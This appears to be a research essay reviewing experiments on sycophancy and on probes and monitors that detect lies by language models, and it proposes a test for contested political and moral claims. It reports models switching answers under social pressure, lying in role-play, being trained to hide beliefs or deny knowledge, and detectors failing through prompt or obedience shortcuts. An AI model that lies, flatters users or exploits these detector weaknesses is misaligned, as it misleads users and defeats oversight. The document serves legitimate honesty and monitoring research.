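Changing an answer under pressure can be an improvement if the original answer was wrong. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models accept helpful pressure more often than harmful pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. Before the question, they told the model that experts, or most other respondents, favoured one of the options, but gave no reasons.

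The harmful compliance rate is the share of correct answers that a misleading note changes. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a helpful note corrects. Their ratio measures how selective a model is:

A = beneficial rate / harmful rate

A model that corrects 40% of its wrong answers and gives up 20% of its correct ones has a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means that it changes its answer equally often in both directions. With strongly worded notes, the results included:

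| Model | Accuracy on facts | Ratio on facts | Accuracy on morals | Ratio on morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 |
| Average of all nine | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish beneficial from harmful pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. The factual finding holds only on average. Three of the nine models had beneficial-to-harmful ratios below 1, and dividing the average beneficial rate by the average harmful rate gives 1.26 instead of 1.58.

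The moral half has a more serious problem. The accuracies in the table come from questions without a note, and on moral questions they are what guessing would produce. Both compliance rates measure how often a model switches to the option it had rejected, and they differ only in whether the label counts that option as right or wrong. Suppose a model changes its answer on 37% of all questions when a note favours the other option. If the labels are unrelated to its original answers, about 37% of its "correct" answers and 37% of its "wrong" ones will change, so the ratio will be 1 however good or bad its moral judgement is. The factual results show the same pattern, since the model with an accuracy of 53.0% had a ratio of 1.05.

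To test whether ambiguous questions could explain their results, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. The moral ratio was still 0.94. But their counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions met this condition, compared with about 360 if the models had guessed independently. On those questions, the models' answers matched the labels only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

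Incorrect labels, a problem in how Kim and Flanigan turned the scenarios into choices between A and B, or a shared preference for one letter could produce this result. A preference for one letter could do so because each letter was correct for half of the questions. A lack of moral knowledge is less likely, because Ying and colleagues' probes separated short ETHICS scenarios with an AUROC above 0.95 in Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama model that scored 49.4% here.

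The ratio of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence that models treat moral pressure differently from factual pressure. A fairer test would use moral questions that models answer well above chance, whichever order the options are in. It still couldn't include a claim like "eating meat is wrong", because neither direction would count as helpful.

Some of the results don't depend on the labels, because they measure how easily a model changes its moral stance, whether or not the new stance is better. On average, the models changed about 37% of their moral answers when the note favoured the other option, with rates from about 11% for Llama 3.1 70B to 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking for brief reasoning first raised the average to about 51%, and telling the models to judge independently lowered it to about 17%.

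### What a monitor can detect on opinions

Suppose a chatbot normally says that the evidence on a $15 minimum wage is mixed, but agrees with a business owner that the policy reduces employment and with a union organiser that it doesn't. A monitor could detect that the chatbot departed from its usual answer both times, in opposite directions. If both replies concern the same place and period, at least one must be wrong, but the monitor can't identify which. If the chatbot also agreed with both sides in a disagreement about eating meat, whether either reply was wrong would depend on one's view of ethics.

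A monitor that reads hidden states would need examples of opinion sycophancy in its training data, at least for models like Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe trained on factual sycophancy reached only 0.61 on opinions. It would also need to compare the model's answer with the answer it gives when the user expresses no view or the opposite one. Otherwise, it could flag a stable preference, like the one for books over films, as sycophancy.

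Agreement alone is a poor sign of sycophancy. When Buchan steered Llama 3 8B away from agreeing with users, its agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics, but also by 14% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. On the ethics of zoos, the model agreed with one side 73% of the time and the other 87%, yet steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%. Buchan suggests that training may have given the model a firmer value on this topic, so similar patterns of agreement can have different causes.

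A change of stance can move a model closer to the truth. If a model first says that people disagree about whether massive voter fraud occurred in 2020, and then agrees with a user who says that it didn't, it has moved from a neutral stance to the correct answer. A monitor for opinion sycophancy would flag this reply just as it would flag agreement with a user who believes the election was stolen.

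## Detecting lies about contested claims

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Someone who sincerely says that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election is mistaken but not lying, while someone who believes it did but denies it to keep a job is lying, even though the denial is true. A lie detector for language models therefore has to compare what a model asserts with what it believes, rather than with the truth.

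| Model's belief about massive fraud in 2020 | Model's answer | Accurate? | A lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't happen | It didn't happen | Yes | No |
| It didn't happen | It happened | No | Yes |
| It happened | It happened | No | No |
| It happened | It didn't happen | Yes | Yes |
| No stable belief | Either | Depends on the answer | No |

Whether "eating meat is wrong" is accurate depends on one's view of ethics, but whether a model is lying when it says so may not. If a model consistently says eating meat is acceptable but, to make a sale, tells a vegan customer that it is wrong, it has misreported its view whether or not there is a moral fact. If the model has no stable view, neither answer is a lie, and a detector has nothing to compare the answer with.

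Some false sentences are not assertions. For example, a user who asks for the best case against a $15 minimum wage knows that the result will be one-sided. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false and intends someone to believe it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) ignores intent and looks for any statement that the model believes is false.

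### Establishing what a model believes

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* measures a model's default belief by sampling five answers to each question, and drops any question the model gets wrong. This filter excludes disputed moral claims, because they have no agreed answer. It also means that the model's belief matches the truth on every remaining question, so a truth detector and a belief detector would get the same score.

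Five samples is also a small number for a disputed question. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time, the chance of five "yes" answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about a third of such questions would look like firm beliefs. With ten samples, the chance falls to 11%. Hollinsworth and colleagues used ten samples in one of their tests and kept a question only if all ten answers agreed.

Ren and colleagues also varied the questions. They asked the model about each claim three times without pressure to lie, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and recorded "no belief" if the answers were inconsistent. They scored honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth. The honesty score doesn't require a correct answer, so it could work for contested claims, but they deliberately left out subjective and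 widely debated ones. Their method also treats an answer like "some people say" as taking no position, and a chatbot would probably give many such answers about abortion or gun control.

Pressuring a model to lie can change its belief instead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model that contradicts an earlier answer may be honest if the new prompt changed what it believes. They also doubt whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to limit belief change by avoiding prompts that claimed to present new evidence. Belief change is a greater concern for contested claims, where a model has less reason to keep its first answer.

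### Lie detectors under role-play

The main experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's default belief, even if the character would have believed it. They chose this definition because the user is exposed to the same falsehood either way.

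They tested the detectors in two ways. In the easier version, true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false ones followed the character's, so the prompt alone gave away the label. In the harder version, both answers followed the character's prompt. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B included:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, without a chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 |
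| Simple facts, in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Simple facts, plus true answers that disobey an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Several probes had evidently learned to detect the prompt, or something else that usually goes with honesty, possibly obedience. In a separate test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The probe trained on simple facts in a chat format had an AUROC of 0.11, which means it nearly always gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the right format.

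The researchers designed the probe in the last row of the table themselves. They added training examples in which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, and labelled the factually correct answer as honest. The probe scored 1.00 on the obedience test, as expected from its training, but it also did best under role-play. It may still rely on a shortcut that nobody has tested for. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the study's tests for shortcuts but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

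All the characters contradict settled facts, so the results don't show how the probes would handle a liberal or conservative character. The results for fictional characters give some reason to worry that the probes would do poorly. The new probe did worst on these characters in all three models, and its AUROC for the wizard fell to 0.69 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest this is because models were trained on a lot of text about these fictional worlds, which are internally consistent. Political outlooks may also be internally consistent and well covered in the training data.

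### When the user expects a falsehood

The new probe's training labels count a correct answer as honest even when it disobeys an instruction to be wrong, whereas Ying and colleagues counted such answers as dishonest. They gave a model the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by true and false statements, and labeled the true ones as lies because the user would now expect falsehoods.

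A probe trained on these inverted examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. It could have fit its labels by learning either whether a statement was false or whether it was what the user expected. A probe that learned only falsehood would have ranked ordinary statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that learned only what the user expected would have scored near 1, because users who ask for a fact expect a true one. The result is closer to the first, but it suggests the probe learned a mixture of the two.

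Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on the inverted examples, where a probe that detected only truth would have scored near 0. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything. Given the labels, that probe must have used information about what the user had asked for as well as about literal truth.

Developers of a monitor for contested claims would also need to define a lie in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot that normally supports gun control to argue as a conservative, and it argues against gun control. A detector that compares the answer with the chatbot's default belief should flag it, while one that takes the request into account should not. The two detectors' error rates would be comparable only if both used the same definition of a lie.

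### Prompted and trained liars

Most tests use models prompted to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether detectors also catch lies that come from training. They first built a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then ran four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four were more accurate on models with greater general capability (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71).

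For the other half of the study, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. Some "knew" that the user was a woman but denied it when asked. A model trained to deny something might just be repeating a phrase, so the researchers looked for signs of the belief elsewhere. They kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and gave the models new tasks where it would matter, such as translating into French, which can require the speaker's gender. The two base models they used acted on the trained gender in 60% and 78% of such cases.

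Detection was much worse on the trained liars. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so that guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

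A language model that read both the reasoning and the answers scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later improved on these figures. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the probe did only about as well overall as asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.91 for each.

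The belief checks that Cooney and colleagues used would suit moral claims better than comparing a model's statements with a known answer. For example, asking a model to plan a dinner menu could reveal its view about eating meat even if nobody mentions ethics.

### The same words, honest or not

Liars' Bench, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests lie detectors on answers that the models wrote themselves. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. As in the role-play study, this rule only works for questions with a known answer.

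On most of the datasets, standard probes did little better than chance at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they knew them. For Llama 3.3 70B, one standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies.

But a classifier that used only whether the reply denied knowledge reached 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials and most of the honest answers were not. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They built a direction from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, and it separated the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.79. This is only modestly better than random directions, 2.5% of which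 scored above 0.73. The direction also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

For a disputed moral question, the closest equivalent is "I don't have a view on that." This is a lie if the model consistently takes a side, but honest if its answers vary. A classifier that reads only this sentence could not distinguish the lie from the honest statement, so this would be a good case for testing whether hidden states improve detection. A researcher would have the model give the same denial for claims on which it has a stable stance and claims on which it has none, then compare the two sets.

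### Falsehoods about political events

Two studies come closer to contested claims by using models that developers trained to give official answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models from China 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but were sometimes correct, which suggests that they had the information. The best way to detect false answers was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. The models judged accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated facts did about as well as this method on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

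Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions with newer models. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.98 or more on every model except the smallest. This is the best evidence so far that a lie detector can work on political subjects, but three features of the test limit what it shows about contested claims.

All the questions have factual answers, so they resemble the voter fraud claim more than the claim about eating meat. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for deception, and the researchers used only answers that scored below 10 or above 90, which left out the harder cases in between. The falsehoods all favour the same government, so a detector could do well by recognising official phrasing, without comparing anything with the model's beliefs. This also means the test could not show whether the detector treats two political sides equally.

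The censored models also show a weakness in using default belief as the standard for lying. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the ordinary assistant tended to get wrong. If it gave the official answer five times out of five, that answer would count as its default belief under repeated sampling, and repeating it would not be a lie. The researchers treat such answers as dishonest because the same models give correct information under other conditions, such as after a series of unrelated factual questions.

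Similar training could push a chatbot's default answers on abortion or gun control toward one side or toward careful neutrality. Asking the plain assistant the same question many times would measure the trained answer accurately but wouldn't show whether the model's other outputs depend on a different view. Indirect questions and practical tasks therefore matter more for political claims than for trivia.

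### How many alarms would be right?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Let π be the share of answers that are lies, c the share of lies that the detector catches, and f the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are right is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Consider a hypothetical chatbot that gives 10,000 answers, 200 of which are lies, and a detector that catches 76% of the lies but also flags 5% of the honest answers. The detector catches 152 lies and wrongly flags 490 honest answers, so about 24% of the answers it flags are lies. If it flags 15% of honest answers on political topics and the other figures stay the same, it wrongly flags 1,470 honest answers, and only about 9% of the answers it flags are lies.

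Such a rise is plausible because researchers usually set the threshold on ordinary instructions, and scores can shift in either direction on other material. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe that ranked the denials of hazardous knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but at the usual threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. When they instead set the threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of the honest answers in that dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

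Published catch rates can also be too high. A widely used probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest statements. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. If 2% of statements were lies, about 60% of the alarms would still be right, so a low false-alarm rate can matter more than a high catch rate.

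An average false alarm rate can hide a difference between political sides. In the example with 15% false alarms, suppose that half of the honest answers are liberal and half conservative, and that the detector flags 5% of the liberal ones and 25% of the conservative ones. It would wrongly flag 245 liberal answers and 1,225 conservative ones, so five out of six false alarms would be conservative answers. A developer who used the detector to filter or retrain the chatbot would push it to the left while trying to make it more honest.

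### A test for contested claims

The studies above include most of the components needed to test contested claims, but none combines them. Researchers would first establish the model's stance on each claim. They could ask whether eating meat is wrong, whether it is acceptable, and which of two opposing statements is more accurate, with the options in both orders and at least ten samples for each wording. They would repeat this with a liberal user, a conservative user and a user who gives no hint of their politics, since models adjust their answers to the apparent views of the person asking. They would also check the answers against practical tasks, such as planning a menu. The model would count as having a stance on a claim only if the results agreed.

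The next step is to add an incentive to misreport. For example, the researchers could tell the model that it is a chatbot working for a campaign group, which will cancel its contract unless the answers support the group's position. They should give no arguments for that position, because arguments could change the model's view. After each answer, they would remove the incentive and ask again. If the model kept its new position, they would leave the example out, since the answer might no longer be a lie.

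The group's position should match the model's stance half of the time:

| Model's stance | Group's position | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | For | Honest |
| For | Against | Against | Lie |
| Against | Against | Against | Honest |
| Against | For | For | Lie |

The model obeys the group in every row, and each answer, "for" or "against", is honest in one row and dishonest in another. A detector that tracked only obedience or political side would therefore score 0.5. The researchers could also include answers in which the model resists the group and states its own view, to check that the detector doesn't classify disobedience as dishonesty.

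The balance between rows will be hard to achieve if the model leans to one side. Suppose it has stable views on 100 political questions and takes the liberal side on 80, and researchers collect an honest and a dishonest answer to each. Then 80 of the 100 lies are conservative answers, but only 20 of the 100 honest answers are. A detector that only recognised conservative answers would have an AUROC of 0.80. To prevent this, the researchers could use equal numbers of liberal and conservative stances, or test two models with opposite stances on the same claims. With two models, the same sentence would be honest from one and a lie from the other, as in the comparison of hidden goals by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

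The results should give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each side, using the same threshold for both. Comparing the sides takes a fairly large sample. With 100 honest answers per side, false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% could easily differ by chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points. With 1,000 per side, the standard error is about 1.2 points.

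The detector should also be compared with a classifier trained only on the words of the same conversations, and with a language model that reads them. The classifier that reached 0.916 on denials of knowledge shows how much can be detected from wording. If a probe did no better than these baselines on contested claims, using hidden states would have added nothing, however high the probe's AUROC. A fair comparison would give the baselines the prompt as well as the answer, because the prompt shows what the group wants.

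The model will have no stable stance on some claims, and the researchers should report how many. They should also run the detector on the model's answers about these claims. Any answer flagged as a lie is a false alarm, because the model has no stable stance to contradict, so a high rate of flags would suggest that the detector responds to disputed subjects rather than to lies.
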